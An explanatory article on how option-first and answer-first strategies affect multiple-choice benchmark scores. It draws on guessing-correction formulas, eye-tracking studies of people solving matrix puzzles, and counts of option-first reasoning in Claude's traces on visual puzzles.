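# Option-First and Answer-First Strategies in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks

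## How options enter a multiple-choice score

A multiple-choice benchmark is a fixed set of questions, each with a short list of possible answers, that researchers use to test AI models. The model picks one answer per question, and its score is the share it gets right. Language models take these tests as text, while vision-language models also take questions that contain images and sometimes choose among images as answers. A model can solve the question first and then look for its result in the list, or it can work from the list, ruling answers out or trying them in turn. Both methods can lead to the same choice, and only the choice is scored, so two models with the same score may differ a good deal in how many questions they could have answered without the list.

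### The parts of a question, and why benchmarks use the format

Testing specialists call the question without its answers the stem, and the answers on offer the options. One option, the key, is correct, and the rest are distractors. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) defines distractors as plausible-sounding wrong answers meant to test for misunderstandings. Without the options, the question is in open-ended format, and the model has to produce an answer instead of picking one. Some stems, such as "Which of the following is a mammal?", don't make sense without their options.

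Balepur and colleagues trace the multiple-choice format to Frederick Kelly's Kansas Silent Reading Test of 1914 and the intelligence tests that the US Army ran in 1917. Scoring by hand was the main constraint until machines took over, and cheap scoring has been the format's main attraction ever since. *AAPM WGTEACH Report 366*, a guide to teaching medical physics, quotes a study of the American Advanced Placement exams by Lukhele, Thissen and Wainer. The study found that questions with written answers cost about 300 times more to score than multiple-choice questions, and that a 75-minute multiple-choice test was as reliable as a 185-minute written-answer test.

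Benchmark builders used multiple choice because a program can grade an answer in any subject by comparing its letter with the key, and because two models that answer the same questions get directly comparable scores. Free text is harder to grade automatically. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) note in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* that automatic grading of free text is feasible mainly where the answers are numbers or otherwise easy to parse. MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark from 2020, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Balepur and colleagues count 32% of the tasks in the evaluation suite HELM as multiple choice, and 71% of those OpenAI reported for GPT-4.

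Early evaluations usually had the model score each option separately, so it could not weigh one option against another. According to Balepur and colleagues, practice shifted after Robinson and Wingate showed in 2023 that the stem and all the options could go in a single prompt. This format lets the model see all the options together, which is closer to how people take tests.

### Two strategies and the cases between them

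An answer-first strategy means solving the question independently and then matching the result to an option. The term doesn't describe whether the model states its answer before or after its explanation. An option-first strategy means eliminating, comparing or testing the options before or instead of solving the question independently.

Psychologists make nearly the same distinction between "constructive matching" and "response elimination". *Visual-Imagery-Based Analogical Construction in Geometric Matrix Reasoning Task* (Yang, McGreggor and Kunda, 2022) sets out the steps of both for Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which one picks the picture that completes a grid. In constructive matching, the solver infers a rule from the grid, applies it to produce the missing picture, and compares that picture with the options. In response elimination, the solver infers one rule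 from the grid and another from the grid with an option filled in, and eliminates that option if the rules differ.

A simple arithmetic question helps compare the routes. A taxi charges $7 plus $3 a mile, and a ride costs $52. How many miles long was the ride? The options are 12, 15, 17 and 20.

An answer-first model uses the options only in the last step. To solve 3x + 7 = 52, it subtracts 7 from 52 to get 45, divides by 3 to get 15, and then finds 15 among the options.

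A model that eliminates options might calculate that 17 miles would cost $51 plus the $7 fixed charge, which is too much. This rules out 17 and 20, leaving 12 and 15. If the model then guesses, it will be right half the time without having worked out the distance.

Back-solving means putting each option into the problem to see which one fits. Suppose a taxi charges 7 dollars plus 3 dollars a mile, and the stem asks how far a passenger can travel for 52 dollars. Twelve miles cost 36 + 7 = 43 dollars, which is wrong, and fifteen cost 45 + 7 = 52, which is right. The model doesn't have to guess, but it only has to calculate forwards, from distance to price, while the stem asks for the reverse. This saves little work on a taxi fare, but it could save a lot on an equation that is hard to solve and easy to check. Raman and colleagues call such tactics "plug-and-chug".

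A model can also start answer-first and then use the options to finish. Suppose it subtracts 7 from 52, mistakenly gets 42, and computes a final answer of 14 miles, which is not an option. With nearest-match selection, it chooses the closest option, 15, and still earns the point. Or it might treat the absence of 14 as a sign of error, redo the subtraction, and reach 15 correctly. In the open-ended format, the same model would probably have answered 14 and lost the point.

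Options can help people in this way too. Bennett, Berger and colleagues (1996), in *Differences in Strategies Used to Solve … SAT-Mathematics Items*, looked at questions that were much easier with options than without. The options often left out the wrong answers that people had first reached, so the list may have given them "unintended feedback" or let them choose an option based on an estimate. This help depends on the distractors. If 14 had been among the options in the taxi question, the slip would have gone unnoticed. Raman and colleagues looked at questions that reasoning models (models trained to write out their working before they answer) got right with options and wrong without. Nearest-match selection appeared in about 23% of those cases, so most of the gain must have come from something else.

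Yang and colleagues add another mixed case, which they call option-informed constructive matching. The solver constructs an answer by inferring a rule from the grid, but it takes one of the rule's parameters, such as how to line up two shapes, from an option.

### A simple model of the score

How much can elimination be worth? Suppose a model solves a share *s* of the questions outright. On the rest it eliminates *e* distractors out of *k* options and guesses evenly among those that remain. Its expected accuracy is

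*A* = *s* + (1 − *s*)/(*k* − *e*).

A model that solves half of a set of four-option questions (*s* = 0.5, *k* = 4) and guesses at random among all the options on the rest scores 0.625 on average, with 0.5 from solving and 0.125 from guessing. If it can eliminate two distractors on each unsolved question before guessing, it averages 0.75.

Testers have long tried to take the luck back out. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, gives the usual formula as *R* − *W*/(*C* − 1), with *R* right answers, *W* wrong ones and *C* options per question. The reasoning is that a blind guesser facing four options gets three questions wrong for every one right, so three wrong answers point to one lucky hit. For a model that leaves nothing blank, dividing by the number of questions turns this into

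(*A* − 1/*k*)/(1 − 1/*k*).

Without elimination the correction works perfectly: (0.625 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.5, which is the share the model solved. With two distractors eliminated it gives (0.75 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.667. The formula takes out the luck of a guess among four, but the model was guessing between two. Substituting the first equation into the second gives the general result:

corrected score = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *e*/((*k* − 1)(*k* − *e*)).

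The second term is zero only if the model eliminates nothing or solves everything. Frary makes the same point with a student who knows none of the answers to 15 four-option questions but can rule out one option on each. The student should expect to get 5 right and 10 wrong, which leaves 1⅔ points after the correction. Frary calls "correction for guessing" a severe misnomer and warns against treating the corrected score as an estimate of a fill-in-the-blank score.

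The trouble is not confined to the size of the score. Quite different models can end up in the same place, as the last three rows of this table show for four-option questions:

| Share solved (*s*) | Distractors eliminated (*e*) | Accuracy | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0 | 0.625 | 0.500 |
| 0.500 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.556 |
| 0.500 | 2 | 0.750 | 0.667 |
| 0.625 | 1 | 0.750 | 0.667 |
| 0.667 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.667 |

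The correction also cannot change how models rank on a given test if they answer every question, because corrected scores are then a linear transformation of raw scores, as Frary explains. Separating *s* from *e* requires another measurement. The obvious candidate is open-ended accuracy on the same stems, which is used to calculate the exploitation gap. This gap is accuracy with options minus the accuracy expected from combining open-ended performance with random guessing.

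Adding options only partly solves the problem. With ten options, a blind guess is right one time in ten. But if a model that solves half the questions can still narrow the rest to two options, its accuracy is again 0.75, and its corrected score is 0.722, which is further from the true value of 0.5 than with four options.

This rests on several strong assumptions, including that questions divide cleanly into those the model solves and those on which it guesses. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called the original version, in which examinees either know the answer or guess at random, "usually totally implausible". The assumption is less implausible if examinees can rule out some options before guessing, but the number of options they rule out doesn't capture every degree of knowledge.

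Eliminating options can lower a model's score if it discards the key. *The effect of misinformation, partial information, and guessing* (1980) proves that misinformation always pushes expected scores below those of complete ignorance. Suppose a model discards *e* of *k* options and guesses among the rest. If the key is among the discarded options with probability *m*, accuracy on unsolved questions falls from 1/(*k* − *e*) to (1 − *m*)/(*k* − *e*), which beats blind guessing only when *m* is less than *e*/*k*. A model that discards two of four options therefore has to keep the key more than half the time to gain anything.

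The calculation also assumes, for simplicity, that the model guesses evenly, with no preference for, say, option A, and that *e* is the same on every unsolved question. If *e* varies, using its average understates the benefit. For example, eliminating two distractors on half the unsolved questions and none on the rest gives an average success rate of 0.375 on those questions, compared with 0.333 for eliminating one on each.

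The most doubtful assumption is probably that *s* stays the same whether or not the model sees options. Back-solving, reworking and simply recognising the right answer all turn unsolved questions into solved ones without guessing. Frary gives the example of a spelling test, where switching to multiple choice will raise scores, partly because people can recognise a correct spelling that they could not have produced. Frary sees no theoretical basis for predicting the size of the rise, so it has to be measured by experiment.

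### When elimination is a fault

Whether any of this is a defect depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure. Social scientists call an ability such as mathematical skill a construct, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes as a theoretical quantity that can't be measured directly the way height can. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability its users take it to measure. The same paper describes two criteria for it that go back to Cronbach and Meehl in 1955. Convergent validity requires that different tests of one ability agree, so a model with an above-average score on one mathematics benchmark should also do well on another. Discriminant validity requires that the pattern of scores also separate that ability from others. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from machine learning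 and language processing conferences, warns that when construct validity is low, a high score "may be irrelevant or even misleading".

If a benchmark is meant to measure independent problem solving, elimination is a fault. Someone who asks a model how far the taxi went will not supply four candidate distances, one of them guaranteed to be right. The points that come from *e* have no counterpart in that use, and a model could gain them by getting better at handling lists without improving at mathematics.

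Elimination seems legitimate if the claim is about judging given alternatives. Balepur and colleagues argue that picking from options tests validation while writing an answer tests generation, and that models are not consistent across these two separate skills. A model that grades other models' answers or re-ranks search results uses validation, because it is given the candidates and has to reject the bad ones. Such tasks are not common, though. Balepur and colleagues estimate that only 7.2% of queries in a collection of shared ChatGPT conversations asked for evaluation or comparison.

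Elimination still involves reasoning. Ruling out 17 miles as too far requires understanding how the fare works. Bennett and colleagues found that people also estimated plausible answers and checked them against the stem on open-ended questions, so this checking is not unique to multiple choice. The option list supplies the candidates and the assurance that one of them is correct.

### What different studies observe

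Accuracy alone does not separate solving from elimination, so researchers have used several methods to study the question, and some of their apparent disagreements arise because they observed different things. One method is to read the reasoning trace, the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer. *VISUALPUZZLES* (Song, Ou and colleagues, 2025) examined how models reason and answer on 1,168 four-option visual puzzles, 57% with images as options and 43% with text. A trace records what the model wrote, which may differ from what its answer depended on. For example, a model that got 14 miles, redid the subtraction without writing that down, and answered 15 would leave a trace that looks answer-first throughout, even though it might have stopped at 14 if it had not seen the options.

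Experiments on option timing vary whether the model sees the options before, during or after its reasoning, and other comparisons remove the options altogether. Raman and colleagues did both, with 27 models and 15 benchmarks. These experiments measure how the options affect accuracy. Further work is needed to determine whether a gain comes from elimination, back-solving, feedback or recognition.

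In a choices-only test, the model receives the options but not the stem. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) prompts the model for the correct letter "even though you do not have access to the question". Accuracy above chance means the options contain clues or the model has memorized the test. It does not show that the model relies on those clues when it also has the stem. Researchers can similarly withhold the image from vision-language models.

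In studies of internal states, researchers look inside the network for signs of an answer before the model has written one. In intervention studies, they instruct or train a model to eliminate options, or they change the distractors or the scoring rule, and then measure how much accuracy changes. Research on human test-takers has the advantage that experimenters can ask people what they were doing, though people's accounts are not always accurate.

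## Studies of people solving multiple-choice tests

Psychologists identified these two strategies in human test-takers decades before language models existed. In the 1970s, Richard Snow recorded people's eye movements while they took Raven's Progressive Matrices, then asked them how they had solved the problems. According to von Gugelberg's *Individual Differences in Problem-Solving Behavior in Reasoning Tests* (2026), high scorers tended to study the grid, work out a solution in their heads and then quickly scan the options for a match. Snow later named this answer-first strategy constructive matching. Lower scorers kept looking back and forth between the grid and the options, an option-first strategy that became known as response elimination. Later researchers usually trace both terms to a 1984 paper by Bethell-Fox, Lohman and Snow, who held that people resort to elimination when a problem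 is too hard for them.

*Preventing Response Elimination Strategies Improves the Convergent Validity of Figural Matrices* (Becker, Schmitz and colleagues, 2016) describes a typical item, a three-by-three grid with the bottom right cell empty. Along each row, an arrow turns 90 degrees anticlockwise from cell to cell, and the circles in the first two cells all reappear in the third. Constructive matching means finding both rules and picturing the missing cell, with its arrow and circles, before choosing an option. Someone who has spotted only the arrow rule can use response elimination instead, crossing out every option whose arrow points the wrong way. Elimination is less work because one wrong element is enough to rule out an option.

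### What eye tracking measures

The grid and the options are on separate parts of the screen, so an eye tracker can record which one a person is looking at. Researchers mostly use three measures: the number of switches between grid and options divided by the time spent on the item, the share of that time spent looking at the grid, and the share that passes before the first look at the options.

Suppose two people each take 40 seconds on a question. Anna studies the grid for 30 seconds, then looks at the options and clicks. She first looks at the options 75% of the way through and switches between grid and options only once. Ben first looks at the options after 8 seconds, or 20% of the way through, and switches ten times. Researchers would classify Anna as a constructive matcher and Ben as an eliminator.

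Dividing the number of switches by time matters a good deal, because people who take longer also tend to switch more. Niebaum and Munakata (2023), in *The Development of Relational Reasoning*, found a correlation of 0.85 between the two. The raw number of switches is a poor guide to ability, with correlations between −0.27 and 0.18 in the earlier studies that von Gugelberg collected. The three proportional measures always correlate with ability in the same direction, though the strength varies.

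Two recent studies add to this evidence. In *Individual Differences in Strategy and the Item-Position Effect in Reasoning Ability Measures*, von Gugelberg and Troche (2025) tested 210 people on the advanced version of Raven's test and based their main analysis on the 164 who finished all 36 items. The 2026 study used a different matrix test with 300 people. The seven earlier studies in the table had between 34 and 474 participants.

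| Measure | Sign of constructive matching | Correlation with reasoning ability, earlier studies | von Gugelberg and Troche | von Gugelberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches per unit of time | Low | −0.18 to −0.68 | −0.67 | −0.44 |
| Share of time on the grid | High | 0.26 to 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Share of time before first look at options | High | 0.35 to 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.23 |

The 2025 correlations are between latent variables, meaning a statistical model first removed measurement noise, so they should be higher than raw correlations. The two recent samples probably overlap, because both studies had the same ethics approval and the 2026 paper describes a first batch of 217 people, the same number as in the 2025 study.

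Gaze is only indirect evidence of strategy. A person looking at the grid might be comparing it with a remembered option, and someone who has already worked out the answer might switch between the grid and the options a few more times to check it.

### Who eliminates

The clearest result is that better reasoners look more like constructive matchers. It is less clear what role is played by working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information for a short time. Raden and Jarosz, in *Working memory, strategy, and distraction on gF tasks*, found that people with higher working memory capacity were more likely to use constructive matching, although the order of the two reasoning tasks affected this. In von Gugelberg's study, people who were better at repeating a sequence of highlighted squares switched less often (a correlation of −0.24), but their scores were not significantly related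 to the other two gaze measures. Once the analysis accounted for reasoning ability, working memory had no overall effect on any of the three measures. Earlier studies disagree about whether strategy explains why people with good working memory do well on matrices.

Niebaum and Munakata tested whether elimination suits young children, who can hold less in mind, in a study of 38 six-year-olds, 43 nine-year-olds and 51 adults. The six-year-olds behaved more like eliminators than the nine-year-olds, switching more often (0.47 versus 0.38 times a second) and spending less of their time on the grid (63% versus 77%). But this did not seem to help them, as six-year-olds who switched more often tended to be less accurate. The correlation was −0.67, compared with −0.56 for adults, who took a harder test. Excluding the eleven six-year-olds who scored below chance, and so might not have understood the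 task, barely changed the correlation (−0.65). For nine-year-olds the relationship was weaker and just short of significance.

### What happens on harder questions

If elimination is a fallback, people should use it more as questions get harder. Some studies found this shift, others found more constructive matching on hard questions, and at least one found no change after allowing for time spent.

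Raven's items get harder as the test goes on, which makes the effects of difficulty hard to separate from those of practice and fatigue. The test in von Gugelberg's study mixed easy and hard items throughout. On items one standard deviation harder than average, people switched about 10% less often per unit of time and spent about 1 percentage point more of their time on the grid, which both suggest constructive matching. But they also first looked at the options about 3.6 percentage points earlier than the baseline of 41% of the way through the item, which suggests the opposite. von Gugelberg and Troche found a similar combination as their participants worked through Raven's test.

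These results may be less contradictory than they look. A person who is stuck could glance at the options early to see what kind of answer is needed, then go back to the grid for a long time and switch rarely. The adults in Niebaum and Munakata's study also seem to have mixed their methods. On harder items they switched more often in total but less often per second, which Niebaum and Munakata interpret as construction with some elimination added.

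In von Gugelberg's data, better reasoners also adapted more to hard items, with a larger rise in time on the grid and a larger fall in switching. But people differed more in how their behaviour changed over the course of the test than in how they responded to difficulty, and neither reasoning nor working memory explained the differences in how it changed.

### Strategies in between

Some people combine the two strategies, so two labels don't cover every solver. In 2019, Jarosz, Raden and Wiley described an "isolate-and-eliminate" strategy in which the solver finds one rule, discards the options that break it, and returns to the grid for another rule until one option is left. This solver constructs part of the answer as well as eliminating options. It is uncertain how common these mixtures are. Becker and colleagues cite earlier work by Mitchum and Kelley in which mixed strategies were rare,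 while a later analysis of strategy questionnaires found a distinct group of people who reported using both strategies.

Yang and colleagues distinguish the option-informed construction described earlier from an option-free version, based on a computer program that solves Raven's problems from scanned images. Some of the program's rules build an answer without using the options. For example, the program can line up two pictures, keep whatever appears in only one of them, and look for the result among the options. Other rules require an option. To overlay two pictures to form a third, the program finds where each fits inside the third picture. The last row has no third picture, so the program uses an option to get the positions, builds the overlay and checks it against that option.

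One configuration of the program solves 57 of the 60 problems in the standard Raven's test. A person who looks at the options early may therefore be borrowing from them while still constructing an answer, and eye tracking would have trouble distinguishing this from the start of elimination. The program's score is not evidence of how many people borrow from the options in this way.

### Redesigning the options, then removing them

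Researchers have to change a test to find out whether elimination makes it worse. They judge the result mainly by convergent validity, which here means how well matrix scores correlate with other measures of intelligence.

*Reducing response elimination strategies enhances the construct validity of figural matrices* (Arendasy and Sommer, 2013) reports two studies, the first of which compared solvers who used different strategies in a sample of 418 people. Scores reflected fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, less strongly when people eliminated options. The mental steps in constructive matching agreed with theories of how people solve matrices, and elimination changed those steps. A comparison across groups supported the idea that people fall back on elimination when they find the task beyond their capacity.

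In the second study, with 1,890 people, Arendasy and Sommer redesigned the options to prevent elimination. *Construction and Validation of the HeiQ*, which presents a more recent matrix test, illustrates elimination with a grid where every step adds an element. Anyone can dismiss an option that has too few elements, or that looks unlike all the rest, without working out the full answer. One remedy is to base each wrong option on a plausible reasoning mistake. According to Becker and colleagues, scores on the tests that forced constructive matching correlated more strongly with general mental ability than scores on tests that allowed both strategies.

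Becker and colleagues randomly assigned 151 students on a psychology course to one of three versions of a 38-item matrix test with identical stems. One version had no answer options. Students instead built the answer by clicking on symbols in a kit of 24, and the chosen symbols appeared in the empty cell. The other two versions listed nine options.

The two versions used different distractors. In one item, squares are added along each row, while segments of a circle are subtracted. In the version with rule-based distractors, one wrong option left out the squares, another showed the segments added instead of subtracted, and another showed the squares added down the columns instead of along the rows. In the version with look-alike distractors, the eight options showed a semicircle in four orientations, each with and without the squares. A student who was sure only that the answer included the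 squares could eliminate four of the eight options.

| | Build the answer | Rule-based distractors | Look-alike distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 56 | 50 | 45 |
| Average share of items solved | 44% | 54% | 58% |
| Items with one rule | 64% | 62% | 65% |
| Items with four rules | 24% | 38% | 52% |
| Correlation with intelligence test | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| Correlation with working memory | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

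Removing the options made the test harder, and the effect grew with the number of rules. On one item with four rules, 7% of students constructed the right answer without options, while 62% chose it from among similar-looking distractors. Becker and colleagues suggest that good distractors are harder to write for complicated items. If every distractor broke every rule, the right answer would stand out, so most distractors have to follow some of the rules, which reveals information about the answer.

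The simple model of the score gives a rough estimate of how much of the gain comes from elimination. If students could solve 44% of the items outright and guessed blindly among nine options on the rest, they would average about 50%. The exploitation gap is therefore about 4 points with rule-based distractors and 8 with look-alikes, equivalent to eliminating roughly three and five options, respectively, on each unsolved item. With only about 50 students in each group, a gap of 4 points could easily be chance.

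The correlations with intelligence favour the build-the-answer version, but less clearly than the paper's title suggests. Only 96 of the students took the intelligence test, about 32 per group, and the difference between 0.61 for that version and 0.53 for the one with look-alike distractors is far from significant. The correlation for the version with rule-based distractors was only 0.12, which is odd because those distractors should be harder to eliminate. Either this is sampling error, or something besides elimination affects validity.

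Guessing probably explains little of the differences. Luck weakens correlations, and a blind guess succeeds one time in nine with the options and practically never with the kit. But Becker and colleagues argue that guessing was equally easy in both versions with options, and the correlations for those two versions still differed. Luck should also make a student's results less consistent from item to item, yet internal consistency fell only from 0.93 with the kit to 0.91 and 0.89 with options. A loss that small would lower a correlation of 0.61 to about 0.60.

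*Manipulate Me* reports another comparison in which convergent validity was higher without distractors; with distractors, the correlation was only 0.17. The paper discusses two reasons for this: the distractor-free format prevents elimination, and its items cover a wider range of difficulty. A test with a wider range can better distinguish among both the weakest and the strongest test-takers, whatever strategy they use.

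### Does elimination lower validity, or do weaker solvers fall back on it?

In the eye-tracking studies, elimination may correlate with lower scores because weaker solvers eliminate when they are stuck. They might score even lower if they didn't, so the correlations don't show that elimination is a bad strategy. The results from Becker and colleagues fit this explanation. Options made no real difference on items with one rule, which most students who could use the options could also solve without them, and helped more as the number of rules increased.

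If everyone who falls back on elimination rules out the same number of distractors, accuracy is still a linear function of the share of items solved. Differences between people shrink, but apart from some extra luck, correlations with other tests stay the same. Scores measure solving less well when people differ in how many distractors they eliminate. With eight options, someone who solves 60% of the items and guesses blindly on the rest will average 65%. Someone who solves 30% and guesses between two remaining options on the rest will also average 65%. If weaker solvers eliminate more, as in the fallback account, it will be hard to tell these two people apart by their scores.

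So both answers can be true, and falling back may be what lowers validity. Some of the variation in strategy also seems to come from habit. Raden and Jarosz found that people used much the same strategy across two reasoning tasks, regardless of working memory. Such habits would add differences in scores that have little to do with intelligence.

A reasonable argument for elimination is that it rewards partial knowledge, which has some value. Weber, Krieger and colleagues (2023), in *A Log File Analysis on the Validity of Partial Solutions*, recorded the clicks of 198 students who built their answers from a kit. On one item with two rules, 64 students got exactly one rule right and so failed. Given options, they could have ruled out every distractor that broke the rule they knew. In a second study, with 169 people, the number of rules solved predicted grade point average better than the number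 of complete answers, especially at lower levels of ability. Some of the credit people earn by elimination may therefore reflect real ability, although scoring each rule directly depends much less on luck.

The experiments also varied the options, not the strategy. Becker and colleagues did not track gaze or ask students how they worked, and they acknowledge that they could not check directly whether the kit had ruled out elimination. A cleaner test would randomly assign people to strategies and then compare validity. Mitchum and Kelley did instruct people in constructive matching, but the benefit von Gugelberg reports from that study is that people monitored their own performance better. Present evidence supports fairly well the claims that weaker solvers fall back on elimination and that the design of the options affects validity. It is plausible but less certain that elimination causes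 the loss of validity.

A test that correlates more strongly with intelligence tests may still predict little outside them. *Rethinking rule diversity in figural matrices*, by Weber, Jelen and colleagues, reports correlations of 0.13 to 0.32 between educational outcomes and scores on matrix tests in which people build the answer themselves.

### What carries over to models

Eye tracking can record when a person first looks at the options, but models have no equivalent measure when the stem and options arrive in one prompt, because the options are available before the model writes its first word. An experimenter can set a first exposure to the options only by withholding them at the start. The closest substitute for gaze data is the reasoning trace, which researchers have used to count strategies on visual puzzles.

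People seem to fall back on eliminating options when they can't keep enough rules in mind. This explanation doesn't transfer directly to models, which have different limits and can refer back to the question and their own working as they write. A model might still eliminate options when it is stuck, or it might do so on easy questions because training rewarded it.

The validity figures don't apply to models either, because they describe differences among people. A correlation of 0.61 means that students who did well on the matrices also tended to do well on the intelligence test. Differences in size and training could raise or lower a model's scores on all benchmarks together, so two benchmarks might correlate strongly even if eliminating options helped on both.

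The design used by Becker and colleagues transfers to models much better, since it only requires keeping the stems fixed and changing the options. It is even easier to run on models than on students, because a model can take every version in a fresh session, with no memory of the others. The study needed a separate group of students for each version, since anyone who had seen an item might remember it.

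## What models write when options are text or images

Song and colleagues examined the written reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking and counted how often it turned to the options early, roughly as eye-tracking researchers had done with people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking is an Anthropic model from early 2025 whose thinking users can read. Their benchmark, VisualPuzzles, suits the question because 669 of its puzzles offer pictures as options and 499 offer text. The puzzles need little specialist knowledge and come from the logic section of the Chinese civil service exam, textbooks and three existing collections. For comparison, they also classified the model's reasoning on MMMU, a benchmark of about 11,500 university-level questions with images.

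| Questions | Option-first traces | Answer-first traces |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles with text options | 1.7% | 98.3% |
| Puzzles with image options | 27.5% | 72.5% |
| MMMU questions | 70.7% | 29.3% |

Claude mostly worked from the options on MMMU and mostly solved the puzzles before using the options, but it used the options early far more often when they were images than when they were text.

### How reliable are the labels?

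Some traces are easy to classify. In one puzzle, the task is to find how many more triangles than squares are in a picture, and the options are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Claude counts the squares and then the triangles, row by row, which is an answer-first strategy.

A puzzle about the arrangement of some chairs is harder to classify. Claude writes that the chairs in the question are 180 degrees apart and in profile. It then goes through options A to D, concludes that any of them would fit the angle, and picks A because it has the "cleanest profile view". Claude worked something out from the stem first, but chose its answer by comparing the options. This is close to the isolate-and-eliminate strategy that psychologists found in people, which a two-way label does not cover.

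Neither the paper nor Song and colleagues' project page states how many traces were labelled, how mixed cases were classified, or whether people or a model did the labelling. Other analyses in the paper used between 50 and 200 questions per benchmark. The percentages would fit samples as small as 41 MMMU questions (29 option-first traces), 40 puzzles with image options (11) and 58 puzzles with text options (1). Even with samples that small, chance would be a poor explanation for the difference between image and text options, because the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 16% to 43% for images and from 0.3% to 9% for text.

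The missing labelling rule is a bigger problem than the missing sample size. If Claude solves a puzzle and then spends three paragraphs checking its answer against four similar pictures, a labeller could easily call that option-first because most of the text is about the options. Image options probably need more of this checking than text options, so a loose rule could produce part of the gap by itself.

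Later studies explain their labelling more explicitly, but they label traces for other purposes. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), which trains language models to find the best explanation for a set of observations, has a written rubric that counts an alternative as eliminated only if the trace rejects it for a specific reason, so merely listing the options doesn't count. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) used Claude to label reasoning behaviour in 3,000 traces, 300 from each of ten multimodal models, and compared annotators with one another. Neither study sorts traces into option-first and answer-first, and no published study seems to have repeated Song and colleagues' count on newer vision-language models.

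Labellers disagree even about simpler matters. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) asked two people whether a trace mentioned a hint that the researchers had planted in the question. The two agreed on 91% of text hints and 86% of image hints. Deciding whether a trace used the options "early" surely leaves more room for disagreement. One remedy would be to record how much of the trace comes before the first mention of an option, a measure borrowed from eye tracking, and to count eliminations in the style of *CEDAR-GRPO*. The first measure would distinguish traces that turn to the options early from those that check them at length only at the end.

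### Option type or puzzle type?

If the labels are roughly right, the largest difference is between the benchmarks. Claude's option-first rate was 43 points higher on MMMU than on puzzles with image options, and 69 points higher than on puzzles with text options. Among the puzzles, the rate was 26 points higher with image options than with text options. Song and colleagues list MMMU's answers as text, so both the highest and lowest rates occurred with text options, and image options can't explain the option-first traces on MMMU.

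The content of the questions is a more likely cause. Song and colleagues had GPT-4o list the background knowledge needed for 50 questions from each benchmark, and people corrected the lists. MMMU questions needed 3.9 items on average, compared with 1.1 for the puzzles. When a question depends on a fact, there may be little to derive, and recognising the right option is the natural way to answer.

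Difficulty does not explain the gap between the benchmarks well. Claude went to the options more often on MMMU, where it scored 75.0%, than on VisualPuzzles, where it scored 48.2%. People, by contrast, seem to fall back on elimination when a problem is too hard for them.

The comparison within VisualPuzzles has a different weakness, which is that the type of puzzle largely determines the type of option.

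| Puzzle type | Image options | Text options | Claude's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic (following a procedure, such as counting) | 29 | 233 | 67.2% |
| Deductive (drawing conclusions from premises) | 55 | 145 | 61.5% |
| Spatial (turning or folding shapes, judging positions) | 170 | 116 | 37.1% |
| Analogical (finding the same relationship in a new pair) | 211 | 0 | 44.1% |
| Inductive (finding the rule behind a pattern) | 204 | 5 | 31.1% |

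All 211 analogical puzzles have image options, as do 204 of the 209 inductive ones, against only 29 of the 262 algorithmic ones. To see how much this matters, suppose option type makes no difference at all. Claude goes option-first on 43.6% of analogical and inductive puzzles and on 1.3% of the others, in whatever form the options come. The rate for puzzles with image options is then

(415 × 0.436 + 254 × 0.013)/669 = 27.5%,

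and for puzzles with text options it is

(5 × 0.436 + 494 × 0.013)/499 = 1.7%.

These match the published figures exactly if the labelled traces had the same mix of puzzles as the whole benchmark. The published figures also fit the opposite assumption, that only option type matters, so they are not evidence for one assumption over the other.

Spatial puzzles could separate the effects of puzzle type and option type, because 170 of them have image options and 116 have text. If only puzzle type matters, Claude should go option-first on the same share of both groups. If only option type matters, the shares should differ by about 26 percentage points. To check this, Song and colleagues would only need to split their existing labels by puzzle type. The two groups may still differ in other ways, since a puzzle that asks for a folded shape will tend to have pictures as options, while one that asks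 for a distance will tend to have numbers.

The same problem affects the accuracy figures. Song and colleagues compared people and three models on the two kinds of option and found lower accuracy with images, especially on hard puzzles. Human accuracy fell from 93% on easy puzzles to 73% on hard ones with text options, and from 92% to 40% with images. On hard puzzles, the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 58% with text options and 20% with images, below the 25% expected from guessing. Song and colleagues conclude that image options add considerable complexity. But 127 of the 145 hard puzzles with image options are inductive, compared with none of the 33 with text options. Inductive puzzles are hard for people too, with a median score of 50%, compared with 88% on algorithmic ones. The drop may be due more to the difficulty of finding the rule than to the image options.

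Claude isn't among the three models in that comparison, and the paper doesn't report Claude's accuracy separately for option-first and answer-first traces. So we can't tell from this study whether going to the options early helped.

### Why pictures might bring out option-first traces

Song and colleagues attribute the higher rate with image options to "the added complexity of visual comparison". Comparing pictures is hard for models. *VRIQ* (2026), a benchmark of visual reasoning, describes a model with image tools working on a three-by-three grid of circle patterns. Over 352 seconds, the model cropped out cells and options 13 times and ran circle detection eight times. It counted four black circles and ten white in both A and B, and one black and ten white in both C and D. Even if the model had found the rule, these counts could at best have narrowed the options to two.

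It is less clear why this should make a trace option-first. A model that solves the puzzle first still has to compare its answer with the pictures, so a difficult comparison should make the end of the trace longer without changing how it starts. The model may try to match its answer, fail, and start again from the options, or the labellers may have counted long comparisons as option-first.

Another possibility is that some answers are hard to put into words. Claude can write "3" after counting triangles, but it has no equally short way to describe an irregular figure with two notches and a diagonal stripe, and it can't sketch the figure in a text trace. The options give it something concrete to describe. If so, a model might form much the same expectation of the answer in both cases but write it down only when the answer is easy to put into words.

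Analogies raise a slightly different problem, because the stem may not determine a single answer. VisualPuzzles takes 194 of its questions from VASR, a collection of visual analogies. Someone who has worked out the relationship between the first two pictures knows what sort of picture should complete the second pair, but many pictures could fit. Looking at the options early is then more a way to find out what the question requires than a shortcut.

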